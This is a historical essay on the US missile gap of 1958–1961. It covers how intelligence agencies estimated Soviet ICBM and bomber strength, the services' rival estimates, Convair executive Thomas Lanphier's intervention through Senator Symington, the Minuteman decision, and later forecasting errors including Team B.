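Part of the drop between 1958 and February 1960 came from estimating what the Soviet Union probably would build instead of what it could build. Defense Secretary Thomas Gates cited this change when he told Congress in January 1960 that there was no missile gap. Senators suspected that the administration had changed the basis of the estimate to make the danger disappear. A week later, under long and hostile cross-examination, Dulles insisted that the CIA also had better evidence about Soviet plans.

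By August 1960 the agencies could no longer agree on a single range. They drew up three illustrative Soviet programmes, which appear in the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, and each agency said which it found most likely. Dulles chose the middle one, the Air Force the largest, and the Army and Navy the smallest. The intelligence chiefs of the State Department and the Joint Staff favoured a level between Dulles's choice and the Air Force's. The CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) give the matching figures for mid-1961. They also show that by May 1961 the CIA had cut its figure from 150 to between 50 and 100, and that it thought "a rigid interpretation of the evidence" could lead to fewer than 50.

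The formal estimate of June 1961 gave a range of 50 to 100 Soviet missile launchers. In September the CIA's acting director told the White House that this range was "probably too high" (Cabell, *Memorandum from Gen. Cabell to Gen. Taylor*, 1961). On 21 September the agencies settled on 10 to 25 in NIE 11-8/1-61 (State Department, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, 1961). The low end assumed a few launchers at the test range and one other site, while the high end allowed for sites the United States had not found.

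Even the low end was more than double the true number, which later analysis put at four. Daniel Ellsberg's statement that the 1961 estimate credited the Soviet Union with four ICBMs therefore gives the correct number of missiles, but the estimate itself gave a higher one. The agencies' September 1961 forecast for mid-1963 was much more accurate. Its range of 75 to 125 contains the later count of 91. In October 1963, the agencies put current strength at 105 to 120 launchers, not counting about 15 at the test range (State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack* (1963)).

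### Estimating without evidence of deployment

In the late 1950s the United States knew a good deal about Soviet missile tests but almost nothing about Soviet missile bases. In *Starting to Crack a Hard Target*, David (2020) describes what each intelligence source could reveal. German scientists who had worked in the Soviet Union after the war described early designs, but they had been kept out of a separate Soviet programme. Intercepted radio traffic revealed construction at Tyuratam, the ICBM test range in Kazakhstan, from 1955. A radar in Turkey tracked launches of shorter-range missiles from another range. U-2 spy planes photographed Tyuratam in August 1957 and did not return until 1959, partly because President Eisenhower thought the flights extremely provocative and often refused them.

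Analysts had to infer the rest, and the pace of testing was their best clue. In November 1958 a panel of outside experts under Laurence Hyland of Hughes Aircraft expected the Soviets to have carried out 30 to 40 ICBM tests by July 1959, but the actual total was 25. When Dulles convened the panel in August 1959, it therefore concluded that the programme was "deliberate" and not a crash effort, though it still thought the Soviet Union might deploy as many as 400 to 500 missiles by late 1962. A missile executive at the manufacturer Convair had already argued that the CIA's count of Soviet tests was too low.

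The agencies based their production estimates on assumptions about factories. Two CIA analysts, Parkinson and Potter, explain in a once-secret history of the episode, reprinted by Bird and Bird, that the low end of the February 1960 range represented the output of one plant and the high end represented the output of two. An assumption about a second plant had also inflated the Bison forecasts.

Analysts also worked backwards from targets, calculating how many missiles the Soviet Union would need to cripple the bases of the Strategic Air Command (SAC), the Air Force's nuclear bomber force, and asking whether Soviet planners would want that many. In one calculation, 400 to 500 ICBMs on launchers in mid-1961 would have given a very high assurance of severe damage to those bases (State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate*). By August 1960 the agencies conceded that the results varied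 too much with the assumptions to be a reliable guide. Yet they based that estimate partly on Soviet "strategic ideas" and on their "sense of the tempo" of the programme. This method comes close to the circular reasoning that Kaufmann counts as a sign of threat inflation.

The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, also exaggerated his country's missile strength. In February 1959 he announced that the Soviet Union had organised the mass production of ICBMs. That June, Parkinson and Potter report, a CIA paper accepted the claim as fact. A rival that exaggerates its own strength makes an overestimate more likely even if nobody at home has anything to sell.

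One inference counted against a large Soviet missile force. American contractors had told the CIA's analysts what it took to deploy missiles in the United States. By that standard, a Soviet force of 500 would need up to 500,000 construction workers and many factories, but the analysts saw no trace of such an effort. They could attribute the missing launch sites to the large areas the U-2 had not covered, but they had no good explanation for the lack of visible activity. The Army went further in a footnote to the August 1960 estimate, arguing that much of the direct evidence was negative and that dismissing it as insufficient "leads to unrealistic over-estimation".

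The Air Force kept a list of suspected launch sites to itself. An interagency committee obtained the list in early 1960, only after its chairman, an Air Force colonel, formally requested it from his own service. The committee's working group examined about 95 locations. It confirmed one, the Tyuratam test range, and judged four others possible and none probable.

### What satellites and a spy added

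The search for missile bases nearly stopped on 1 May 1960, when the Soviets shot down a U-2 on its way to photograph two suspected sites, Plesetsk and Yur'ya, both of which turned out to be missile bases. In August the first successful Corona satellite brought back more usable photography of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights combined. The pictures were less sharp, but they gave analysts the much wider coverage they had lacked. Bird and Bird describe the task as proving a negative. Analysts could infer little about the number of missiles in a country from a photograph of one empty forest, but a great deal from photographs of most of the places where missiles could be.

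Satellite photographs from June and July 1961 showed two ICBM complexes. By September the agencies believed they had good coverage of more than half the territory where deployment was most likely. Many of the suspected sites turned out to have no missiles, and four were still under active study. The sites they did find looked like installations at the test ranges, which made other sites easier to recognise.

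In a CIA report of 16 May 1961, Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence who spied for Britain and the United States, described the missile gap as a hoax. He said that the Soviet ICBM programme was practically non-existent, though he warned that the country would eventually have many missiles. Three weeks later the agencies still put current Soviet ICBM strength at 50 to 100, and said they could not tell whether they had found so little because their coverage was poor or because there was little to find.

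The design of the first Soviet ICBM, the SS-6, explains why the Soviets deployed so few. Its supercooled fuel could not stay in the missile for long, and it needed an enormous launch site, although it was later used for many years as a space rocket. Analysts had taken its continued testing as a sign that the Soviets would deploy it widely. In early 1961 they detected tests of a smaller successor that used storable fuel, and concluded that around 1958 the Soviet leaders had decided to deploy only a few SS-6s and wait for something better.

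The Air Force rejected this explanation in September 1961. Its intelligence chief argued that the SS-6 had been available early and performed well, so the Soviets must have deployed substantial numbers by the middle of the year. But he too had cut his estimate, from at least 120 launchers in June to about 50.

### The medium-range missiles

In the same September estimate, the agencies put the number of Soviet medium-range missile launchers at 250 to 300. These missiles could reach Europe but not the United States. The figure was essentially unchanged from June, and the agencies said they were now more confident in it. They had firmly identified about 50 sites, with some 200 launch pads, in photographs of the area between the Baltic and southern Ukraine. In August 1960 they had forecast 250 launchers for mid-1961, so their forecast for these missiles was about right a year in advance.

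Later estimates were too low. In September 1961 the agencies expected the number of Soviet medium- and intermediate-range missile launchers to level off at 350 to 450 in 1962 or 1963. By October 1963 they had identified about 675 launch positions and admitted that they had difficulty understanding why the Soviet Union wanted so many. They had expected the Soviets to give priority to weapons that could hit the United States, but the Soviets first built weapons that could hit U.S. allies.

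### The CIA's own account

Bird and Bird, both retired CIA analysts, attribute the missile gap mainly to Soviet secrecy, poor intelligence collection, biased analysis, deceptive Soviet announcements and the real success of Soviet missile tests. They call the estimates "reasonable, although erroneous", but say the worst exaggerations came from the service most likely to benefit from an overblown threat. Parkinson and Potter write that the 36 dissenting footnotes to the August 1960 estimate supported the short-term interests of the individual services.

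The CIA is not a neutral source on this history. It was competing with the military services for the right to analyse Soviet forces, and its work on the two gaps helped it win a wider role. As the publisher, the CIA looks good in a history where the services are biased and its own satellites and spies discover the truth. Both accounts do acknowledge that the CIA's own figures were also too high.

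### Did each service's estimate suit its budget?

The footnotes match the services' interests. A large Soviet bomber or missile force strengthened the Air Force's case for its own bombers and missiles, and the Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for the same money. In 1957 the Air Force read the forecast of 400 to 600 heavy bombers as excluding tankers, which made it higher still. The Army thought the forecast was too high, and the Navy preferred its low end. The Air Force also gave the highest forecast of Soviet ICBMs for mid-1963 in each of the four estimates from February 1960 to September 1961.

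Between February and August 1960, the Air Force raised its forecast for mid-1963 from 640 Soviet launchers to 700, a change that is especially hard to defend because the interagency search was failing to confirm a single site beyond the test range at the time. SAC's intelligence officers went further and, according to Kaplan, gave briefings on missiles hidden in barn silos and medieval monasteries. Air Force headquarters would not go that far, but it came to accept that the Soviets were probably hiding missiles.

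The State Department's estimates are the hardest to explain by budgets alone. The department had no weapons to buy, yet its intelligence office leaned towards the high end in February 1960, sided with neither the Army nor the CIA in August, and gave a range above the agreed one in June 1961. It accepted the reduction in September, when the new evidence came in. This record fits worst-case planning better than budgetary motives. The CIA had no weapons programme either, and its forecast of 150 launchers for mid-1961 was nearly forty times too high.

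The Army and Navy also lowered their estimates in a way that their budgetary interests do not explain. Kaplan dates their very low figures to February 1960, but in that month's estimate both services accepted the agreed range of 140 to 200 launchers for mid-1961 and only leaned towards the bottom of it. They lowered their figure to 50 in August, after the search for launch sites had found almost nothing. Their budgetary interests were presumably the same in both months.

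A low estimate may not even have suited the Navy. It was about to deploy Polaris, a missile carried by submarines that would be hard to find, and a grave threat to SAC's air bases would have been a good argument for Polaris. Kaplan suggests that the Navy's numbers were low because of Keith Brewer, the head of its intelligence office, who had worked on nuclear materials during the war and doubted that the Soviets could match American scientists. For years he refused to believe that they had an atomic bomb. If his scepticism shaped the missile figures, the Navy's estimate was closest to the truth partly because he was prejudiced.

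The documents cannot establish motive. The disagreements in the footnotes to the August 1960 conclusions concern evidence and Soviet aims, and none of the footnotes mentions an American budget. The Air Force's intelligence chief maintained that the Soviets wanted military superiority over the United States and would not settle for deterrence. An officer who had spent his career preparing for strategic bombing might well have believed this without any thought of money. Kaplan writes that Air Force analysts were under constant pressure to make their estimates match the service's budget. That is plausible, but the estimates neither confirm nor refute it.

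Whatever the services' motives, their rivalry explains only part of the error. It might explain why the Air Force forecast 200 launchers for mid-1961 while the Army and Navy forecast 50, but not why even the lowest forecast was more than twelve times the actual number.

The Air Force's figures also reached more people than the others did. Symington and most other Democratic critics of Eisenhower heard only the Air Force's estimates, according to Kaplan, and nobody in the Senate knew of the U-2 flights. After 1958 the CIA stopped sending its estimates to contractors, including the RAND Corporation, a research institute that the Air Force funded. RAND's analysts then saw little except Air Force figures. They tested their conclusions about a Soviet attack by assuming 150 or 250 missiles, which they thought was cautious, and did not know that the Army and Navy expected 50.

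## What weapons manufacturers did in the threat debates of 1948 to 1961

The Air Force's view of the Soviet missile programme also reached manufacturers. Thomas Lanphier, an executive at Convair, which built the Atlas ICBM, had heard that the CIA was missing most Soviet missile tests. He told Senator Stuart Symington, and in August 1958 the two men told the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, that his figures were too low. This is the best-documented case of a manufacturer intervening in the estimates, because the sources include Symington's letter to the president, the White House record of their meeting and a CIA analyst's recollections.

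### Lanphier and the missing tests

Lanphier was a war hero known for directing the ambush that killed the Japanese admiral Isoroku Yamamoto. He had been Symington's assistant when Symington was Secretary of the Air Force, and later became president of the Air Force Association. By 1958 he was assistant to the president of Convair. Kaplan, in the chapter that Bird and Bird reprint, points out that a large Soviet ICBM force would have made a large order for Convair's missiles more likely. Symington, a Missouri Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, was preparing to run for president.

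In late July, Dulles had told Symington that the Soviets had launched six ICBMs, four of which were known to have landed in the target area. He said they would have their first ten operational missiles in 1959, or possibly in 1958, and 500 two to three years after that. On 6 August Symington returned with Lanphier and much higher figures for Soviet progress. When Dulles asked where the figures came from, they said their sources were inside the CIA and the other intelligence agencies. On 8 August Dulles gave a Senate subcommittee the same numbers he had given Symington in July.

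Symington then took the matter to Eisenhower. In *Letter From Senator Symington to Eisenhower*, dated 29 August, he cited two unnamed sources on Soviet firings over 3,500 miles or more. One counted about 80 firings, with 60 in 1957 and 20 so far in 1958. The other counted about 55, with 45 in 1957 and 10 so far in 1958. Symington attributed the lower 1958 counts to the time needed to analyse raw data, and thought the same delay might account for part of the CIA's low count. He found it hard to understand how the final figure could be many times smaller than the raw data suggested.

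Secrets had reached Convair informally before. In an interview with WGBH, the Boston broadcaster, Lanphier recalled a visit from a committee of scientists around 1954. Convair showed them an Atlas with five engines, which it needed to carry a heavy atomic warhead. Over lunch, one visitor asked why nobody had told the company about a hydrogen bomb that would weigh only 2,300 pounds. Convair's chief engineer had already heard of the bomb through what Lanphier called the "jungle grapevine", and that afternoon he presented a three-engine design he had prepared secretly. The information about the warhead was correct, so Lanphier had some reason to trust the grapevine in 1958.

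According to the State Department's record of Eisenhower's meeting with Symington, the president had gone over the question with the intelligence chiefs of all the services a day or two earlier. He understood that Lanphier's figures came from working-level intelligence officers. He said such officers saw "bits and pieces of reports, many of dubious reliability", and that Lanphier could not possibly know what the full evaluation had concluded. After recalling the mistaken bomber estimates, Eisenhower warned against buying weapons too early, because correcting mistakes in production takes effort away from development. He suggested that Symington see Defense Secretary Neil McElroy, with the top intelligence officials present.

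Eisenhower knew whom Lanphier worked for, but his recorded objections were to the quality of the information, not the motive of the man who brought it. TIME reported, however, that he privately thought overzealous missile makers were helping to stir up congressional and public demands for larger programmes, and it gave a speech by Lanphier as an example.

Howard Stoertz, the Soviet specialist whom Dulles had called into the August meeting, said in an interview for WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* that the allegation worried Dulles, who looked into it at great length, but nobody found any additional tests. The analysts never learned where the allegation had started. They guessed that someone had combined tests of missiles with different ranges, which would have been easy to do because, by Dulles's figures, the Soviets had fired about 300 shorter-range missiles. According to a later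 CIA history, there had been only ten tests at the Soviet ICBM range by November 1958, compared with the 55 or 80 long-range firings in Symington's letter.

Stoertz saw "a certain amount of vested interest" in Lanphier's intervention, but he also thought the missile makers believed what they said. They were sure that a shortage of money was slowing their own work, and they assumed that Soviet engineers had no such problem. Sputnik seemed to confirm that assumption. A manufacturer could plausibly inflate a threat in good faith this way, because it knows the obstacles in its own programme much better than those in its rival's.

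### Six tests and 500 missiles

The official forecast was already far too high before Lanphier intervened. Kaplan traces the figure of 500 Soviet ICBMs to November 1957, and Dulles gave it to Symington in July 1958, before Dulles had met Lanphier. Symington used it to argue that American plans were inadequate even if the CIA was right, since the United States planned to have only 24 ICBMs in 1960 and 120 to 130 in 1962. The higher test counts only made an already alarming forecast seem too low.

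Symington had noticed a real inconsistency, however. The Atlas programme would have carried out about 100 test flights by the time some 64 Atlases were operational in 1961, yet the Soviets were expected to go from six ICBM tests to 500 operational missiles in two or three years. This was the best argument in his letter for a larger American programme, but it was also a good reason to doubt the missile gap. Either the Soviets had tested many more missiles than the CIA knew about, or they would have far fewer than 500. Symington considered only the first possibility, but the second was correct.

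In October 1958 Dulles ordered his missile committee to re-examine the Soviet programme, noting that the Soviets had not successfully fired an ICBM since late May. His order, CIA's *Soviet ICBM Development Program* (1958), contains twelve questions. Dulles asked whether the Soviets could have hidden tests and whether the slow pace meant that they were in serious difficulty. He also asked how much missile production, construction and troop training should already be under way if the Soviets were to have 500 missiles by 1961 or 1962. He did not mention Symington or Lanphier, and the pause in testing was reason enough for a review, but Stoertz remembered the committee as one of the main places where the CIA checked the two men's claims.

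Laurence Hyland's panel of outside experts reported in November. CIA's *Report of DCI Ad Hoc Panel on Status of the Soviet ICBM* (1958) says that the small number of tests made it less likely that the Soviets would have operational missiles in 1958. The panel still expected them to have about 500 by mid-1962, or by mid-1961 if the programme had overriding priority and went well. It judged Soviet testing to be about twelve months ahead of American testing and, lacking hard facts, thought it "only safe to assume" that the lead would continue. This worst-case assumption kept the estimate high without relying on Lanphier's figures. Stoertz said that the allegation caused confusion but did not change the CIA's estimate.

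According to an interviewer who questioned Stoertz, Lanphier later claimed that intelligence officials had no committee looking for deployed Soviet missiles, and that his and Symington's complaints led Eisenhower to send the U-2 over Siberia to find them. Stoertz did not know whether such a committee existed in 1958, but he rejected the charge that nobody was looking and recalled Dulles asking about deployed missiles as early as 1956. Bird and Bird credit political pressure in general with persuading Eisenhower to resume U-2 flights after a sixteen-month pause. So public alarm over the missile gap did push the government to look harder for the missiles, although nothing ties the decision to resume flights to Lanphier in particular.

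### From a private complaint to a campaign issue

Symington had made defence his issue long before Lanphier came to him. He demanded a special session of Congress after Sputnik, according to American Heritage's *Ike Shrugged Sputnik*. Lanphier gave him grounds for a more specific charge, that the CIA was playing down the danger.

Symington made a version of that charge in public in January 1960, after the administration lowered its estimates of Soviet missiles. "Intelligence books have been juggled so the budget books may be balanced", he said in a Senate statement. *Soviet Power Data Juggled to Balance Budget Symington Says* (Phillips, 1960) reported the statement in the *St. Louis Post-Dispatch*. Symington told reporters that he had taken his concerns to Eisenhower and that meetings had followed, but that Dulles had not changed his estimates. He did not reveal the secret figures of 80 and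 55 tests.

The ratio Symington used in public came from the administration. McElroy had said in 1959 that the Soviets could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. Symington thought this greatly understated the problem. He treated the old estimate as a minimum and the new evidence as a trick, and argued that because the latest official figures had cut estimated Soviet strength by as much as half, the true ratio was more than six to one.

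Symington proposed building more Atlases. He said that idle capacity was available to produce them, and he complained that a recent order for four more squadrons would take effect only after current production ended. His proposal closely matched Convair's commercial interest. Yet Phillips's article mentions neither Convair nor Lanphier, so a reader in St. Louis could not allow for bias as Eisenhower could. Symington admitted that people might call his statement politically motivated, but he did not mention a possible commercial motive.

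It is hard to tell how much this mattered to voters. A New Zealand newspaper thought that fear of the missile gap "preoccupies many Americans" (The Press' *Mr McElroy Leaves The Pentagon* (1959)). Two months later, The Spectator (1960) wrote that Symington had done more than anyone else in public life to publicise the gap. It predicted that defence would be the most discussed issue of the campaign but an insignificant one: "The people listen, and the people shrug." Neither had survey evidence. Symington's opponents also used the issue against him. *Missile Lag Laid to Symington* reported that they blamed the American lag on the late 1940s, when he ran the Air Force and missile research nearly stopped.

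John F. Kennedy, who won the Democratic nomination, had used the missile gap in his 1958 Senate campaign and used it again in 1960. He blamed the lag on "penny-pinching budget cutbacks" and "wasteful rivalries", according to the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*. Day's *Of myths and missiles* shows that he received an intelligence briefing that covered the gap in the middle of the presidential campaign, and suggests comparing his speeches before and after it to see whether he toned down his claims. A journalist quoted in *Where the Missile Gap Went* maintained that Kennedy referred to the gap "very sparingly" and spoke more often of other weaknesses. Lanphier therefore influenced the campaign indirectly at most. He strengthened the conviction of a candidate who lost the nomination to Kennedy, and Kennedy had plenty of other sources for the same claim.

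### Missile makers on the CIA's own panel

Manufacturers also had an official part in the estimates. Hyland's panel had eight members when it met in August 1959. Hyland came from Hughes Aircraft, William Perry from Sylvania's defence laboratory and Albert Wheelon from Space Technology Laboratory, which also advised the CIA on how missile programmes work. Three others were officers from the Army, Navy and Air Force missile programmes. Dulles described the group to Eisenhower as experts "involved in our own Guided Missile Program". If a professional interest in American missiles were enough to make people inflate a threat, this panel should have inflated it.

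It did the opposite when it ruled out a Soviet crash programme. *Memorandum From Allen Dulles to Eisenhower* (Dulles, 1959) enclosed its report, which withdrew an earlier forecast that the Soviets would reach 500 missiles about two years after deploying their first few. The new forecast was still much too high, but the members' revision weakened the case for a larger American force, and it came five months before Symington accused the administration of juggling the books.

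The panel met again in September 1961, with a vice president of Bell Telephone Laboratories and a vice president of RAND among its members. After seeing the new satellite evidence, it concluded that the Soviets had no more than 25 operational launch pads and that the government should substantially lower its estimate of the threat. The official estimate two weeks later gave the same upper limit.

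Hyland's group had much better information than Lanphier. It heard briefings on the tests, the photographs and the intercepted signals, and questioned the analysts. It also reported in private, where an alarming conclusion would not bring publicity, and its members came from competing services and firms. Any of these may explain the difference, or Dulles may have chosen careful people.

The panel pressed hardest for better intelligence. In a memorandum to Dulles, Hyland (1959) argued that high-altitude photography was the only reliable way to find Soviet missile sites and deserved the highest national priority. He asked for more U-2 coverage of railway lines near a suspected site in the Polar Urals. U-2 photography never settled how many missiles the Soviets had deployed, but satellite photography did in 1961. Still, a defence executive was urging the government to collect evidence that could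 have weakened the case for more American missiles.

### What contractors could and could not secure

Anti-communism in the aircraft industry had motives besides selling aircraft. The Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Cold War Resartus* traces some of it to business opposition to Roosevelt's New Deal. Glenn L. Martin, a manufacturer who had previously kept out of politics, wrote to a Kansas newspaper editor in March 1946 that America seemed "in for its share of revolution also". In that passage he was alarmed by the labour movement. Martin was spreading fear of upheaval, but his letter had no obvious connection with orders for bombers, and it provides little evidence of how the industry influenced estimates of Soviet strength.

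A stronger version of the industry argument is that contractors and the armed forces formed a lasting alliance that kept the contractors in business. Its supporters can point to the list of leading aerospace suppliers, which hardly changed from year to year during the Cold War. Eugene Gholz (2000) tested the theory on Curtiss-Wright, a company that fell off the list. It had been the second-largest manufacturer in the United States and a leading defence contractor. Its engines powered most American aircraft in the Second World War, according to *Curtiss-Wright Corporation*. After the war its military contracts declined rapidly. The company converted military engines for airliners and in 1949 replaced its president with a man known for cutting production costs, but it never regained its place.

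If connections and size protected contractors, Curtiss-Wright should have been among the safest. Gholz studied its three divisions separately and compared four explanations of what the government bought: the military-industrial alliance, the demands of technology, free-market competition, and what he calls the bureaucratic-strategic perspective. The last, which emphasises the government's own organisations and strategic aims, fitted the evidence best.

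Gholz's result concerns who won contracts, so it does not rule out exaggeration by firms that wanted them. One firm's collapse, when many others survived, also does not show that connections were worthless. But the result weakens the motive critics attribute to manufacturers, because a frightened government might spend more on defence and still buy from a competitor. This may be why Lanphier's ally asked for more Atlases, not just more missiles, when the Titan, Polaris and Minuteman missiles were competing for the same money.

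On 17 January 1961, three days before he left office, Eisenhower used his farewell address to warn the country about the "military-industrial complex". According to the Naval History and Heritage Command, people have long disputed whether such a complex exists and, if so, why it has influence. The address is useful evidence because Eisenhower had spent years resisting demands for more missiles and had dealt personally with Lanphier's claims. But he was also defending his own budgets against critics who said those budgets had left the country exposed. In the missile-gap debate, the military played a much larger role than industry.

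### The Air Force, Congress, the press and Khrushchev

Even the Lanphier episode seems to have started in the Air Force. By Kaplan's account, officers in Air Force Intelligence thought the CIA was greatly underestimating Soviet testing. They feared that if the CIA's view prevailed, the official estimate would fall and endanger the Air Force's own missile programme. Their story spread to Lanphier, who was close to the service, and through him to Symington. Lanphier did not invent the story, but he lent it the authority of a missile builder and got it a hearing with Dulles.

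The Air Force could also address the public without a manufacturer's help. General Thomas Power, the head of Strategic Air Command, publicly claimed that the Soviets could destroy American retaliatory forces. Parkinson and Potter write in Bird and Bird's collection that influential senators, including Symington, Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson, often supported Air Force generals who challenged Eisenhower's policy.

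Congress had a more visible effect on the CIA than Convair did. After the hostile Senate hearing of January 1960, an angry Dulles intensified the search for Soviet missiles, and the agency formed a new task force of about 30 analysts. Parkinson and Potter believe that the senators' scepticism influenced the next several estimates, but they do not say in which direction. The CIA's forecast for mid-1961 hardly changed over the following six months.

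Outside advisers could spread the error in official estimates without adding to it. The Gaither committee, which the government appointed in 1957, warned that the Soviets might be able to disarm the United States in a surprise attack within a few years. Kaplan writes that the committee's members had no way of knowing how weak the missile estimates were. Whatever interests the members had, the intelligence agencies had already given them an alarming estimate.

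Stoertz recalled that the columnists Joseph and Stewart Alsop named the missile gap and used it to argue that Eisenhower was reacting too slowly. Joseph Alsop attacked the CIA when it lowered its estimates, but he also helped end the story of the gap. Four days after the agencies adopted the much lower estimate of September 1961, he published its main conclusion in *The Washington Post*, that the estimated maximum number of Soviet ICBMs had fallen from about 200 to "well under 50".

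The historian Timothy Naftali told an audience at the JFK Library that in late 1959 Nikita Khrushchev decided to spend less on his armed forces and more on consumers, and to rely on missiles that would take years to build. To hide his weakness in the meantime, he behaved like the stronger side, above all over Berlin. He may have known how well this was working, because the Soviets had recruited an American Army colonel, William Whalen, who had access to the national intelligence estimates, according to another historian, John Prados. Naftali doubted that any president could safely have told the public that Khrushchev was bluffing without good intelligence to prove it.

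Kennedy and his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, discussed who was to blame for the missile gap myth in a conversation that Kennedy secretly recorded. McNamara blamed "emotionally guided but nonetheless patriotic individuals in the Pentagon" for creating it. Kennedy joked that he was one of the people who had spread it, and later suggested that the Eisenhower administration had contributed too. In the library's account of the recording, neither man blamed the manufacturers.

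## What happened to budgets and later estimates after the missile gap closed

By the end of September 1961, American officials knew that the Soviet Union had very few ICBMs. Six years later, the United States had 1,000 Minuteman ICBMs on alert, according to the National Park Service's *Backbone of the US Nuclear Arsenal*. The Air Force had asked for 2,600, which suggests that the buildup was restrained even though it continued.

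### The Minuteman decision

In *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy*, which reached the White House shortly after 23 September 1961, McNamara recommended 900 Minuteman missiles in hardened silos and 100 on mobile launchers by mid-1967. The Air Force wanted 2,300 in silos and 300 on mobile launchers. Over five years, the services' proposals for missiles, bombers and submarines would have cost about $10 billion more than his $31.3 billion plan.

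McNamara's main argument did not depend on the new estimate. His staff assumed a well-planned Soviet surprise attack and calculated what the surviving American weapons could destroy in good, middle and bad cases for the United States. The services' larger force added nothing against Soviet cities. In 1967 either force would destroy 79% of urban industrial floor space in the middle case and 68% in the bad one. McNamara concluded that the extra weapons brought "strongly diminishing returns", but his tables support this less clearly for military targets. In the bad case, his force would destroy 43% of the unprotected Soviet ICBM sites and the services' force would destroy 97%. The Air Force therefore had an argument for the larger force if the aim was to destroy Soviet missiles. McNamara thought it was almost certainly impossible to build a force that could disarm the Soviet Union by striking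 first, and that trying might provoke an arms race.

The old fears still influenced the plan. McNamara estimated that the Soviets had 25 to 50 launchers, although the agencies had just agreed on 10 to 25. He expected them to have 200 to 400 in mid-1964, yet he planned an American force of about 850, enough to match even the Air Force's forecast. The Soviets had about 209. His list of targets for 1967 included up to 1,100 hardened Soviet missile sites, half of the list's maximum total, though he acknowledged that there was no sign the Soviets were hardening any.

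To guard against the remaining uncertainty more cheaply, he proposed expanding the factories so that they could produce more than 60 Minutemen a month, without ordering that many. A new missile would take about 26 months from order to deployment, and he was confident of detecting a Soviet build-up in time to respond.

McNamara also had support within the military. For the 1963 budget, the Air Force wanted 600 more Minutemen in silos, while the Army and Navy chiefs each supported at most 100, the number he chose. The State Department's list of documents from that September shows that Curtis LeMay, the Air Force chief of staff, sent in his recommendations on the 18th, three days before the agencies adopted the new estimate, so the Air Force was not simply defying it.

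Two years later, the estimates of Soviet strength were still low, and Gordon, the budget director, tried to trim the force. In his December 1963 *Memorandum from Gordon to President Johnson, December 9*, he proposed postponing the last 50 missiles and slowing other Minuteman work to save $571 million in the next budget. He listed the objections he expected. One was that any comparison with the Soviet Union was uncertain. Another was that McNamara's plan was already far below what the Air Force wanted and that the other chiefs had accepted it. This second objection had nothing to do with Soviet missiles and relied on the size of the Air Force's request, which made 1,000 missiles seem modest.

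In a 1967 speech, McNamara conceded that the United States would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. The corrected estimate had helped him refuse an increase but did not lead him to reconsider the force he had already planned.

### Forecasts that were too low

By then the Soviet Union was building ICBMs quickly, and the American agencies were underestimating how many it would build. Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, a chapter published by the CIA, compares the agencies' forecasts with the number of launchers the Soviets eventually had.

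| Year of estimate | Forecast | Actual number |
|---|---|---|
| 1963 | 400–700 by mid-1969 | 858 |
| 1964 | 400–700 by mid-1970 | 1,371 |
| 1965 | 500–1,000 by mid-1975 | 1,601 |
| 1966 | 800–1,200 by mid-1976 | 1,601 |

Forecasts one or two years ahead were usually accurate, because satellites could photograph silos under construction. Longer forecasts depended on decisions Soviet leaders had not yet made. In the 1963 estimate, which the State Department has published, the agencies wrote that the Soviets did not "appear to be seeking to match the US in numbers of delivery vehicles". The agencies thought a few hundred protected missiles would be enough to deter an attack. Garthoff finds this hard to understand, since the United States also wanted deterrence and was building more than 1,000.

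Even the Air Force underestimated the Soviet build-up. In its 1964 dissent, it forecast 600 to 900 launchers for mid-1970, and the top of that range was about a third below the true number. Its forecast was still higher than those of the other agencies, as one would expect given its interest in a larger budget. But if the Air Force had been inflating threats at will, it probably would not have underestimated the largest missile build-up of the decade.

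The strategist Albert Wohlstetter made these errors famous in his 1974 article *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* Many critics of the Pentagon believed that it habitually exaggerated Soviet plans, that America then overbuilt, and that the Soviets responded in kind. Wohlstetter pointed out that the forecasts had been too low through most of the 1960s, so they could not have driven such a spiral. He was right about those years, and his article is good evidence that the missile gap was not typical. But by Garthoff's account, every main estimate from 1974 to 1986 overstated how fast the Soviets would modernise their nuclear forces.

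### Team B

The low forecasts helped to cause the later high ones, because officials grew more worried about Soviet aims when the build-up exceeded what had been forecast. By the mid-1970s several hard-line members of the president's intelligence advisory board thought the estimates were complacent. They proposed that a panel of outsiders with a darker view of the Soviet Union write a competing estimate from the same secret data. William Colby, the CIA's director, refused, but his successor, George Bush, agreed in 1976. The panel, led by the historian Richard Pipes, became known as Team B.

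Team B reported that the Soviets were preparing to fight and win a nuclear war, and that within ten years they might expect to have enough military superiority to challenge vital Western interests directly. Garthoff, who had disputed such views at the time, concludes that nearly all of Team B's criticisms of the official estimate proved wrong. Team B forecast 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, but there were 235. It expected a mobile missile-defence system that the Soviets never fielded. It denied that the civilian economy was holding back Soviet strategic forces, just as Soviet leaders were slowing the growth of military spending. When it found no evidence that the Soviets could detect submarines without using sound, it treated the lack of evidence as ominous.

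Historians disagree about how much influence Team B had. Podvig (2008) writes in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* that its conclusions affected the official view of Soviet intentions. Garthoff thinks its direct effect was small, though it encouraged the military services and made some CIA statements more cautious. He attributes later increases in estimates of missile accuracy to new Soviet tests, not to Team B's arguments. Manufacturers play no part in his account.

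A competing estimate was a reasonable idea, since rival analysts had helped to deflate the bomber gap. In that case the CIA's economists had found evidence the Air Force had overlooked, whereas Team B had the same evidence as the official analysts. The board wanted members who already distrusted the official conclusion, and nobody appointed a second panel to look for errors in the opposite direction.

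### What Soviet forces cost

Also in 1976, the CIA roughly doubled its estimate of the defence burden, the share of Soviet output that went to the armed forces. Its earlier studies had put it at 6 to 8% of gross national product (GNP). According to *The CIA's Goof in Assessing the Soviets*, a press article from the time, the old figures showed the burden falling by about half since the mid-1950s, while the new ones showed no such fall. Members of Congress wanted to know how the agency had been so wrong.

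Most of the change came from prices. The CIA had learned that Soviet factories used far more resources to make a given weapon than the agency had assumed. A tank that costs twice as much to build is no more dangerous, so the revision meant that the Soviet Union was less efficient than the CIA had thought, not that it was better armed.

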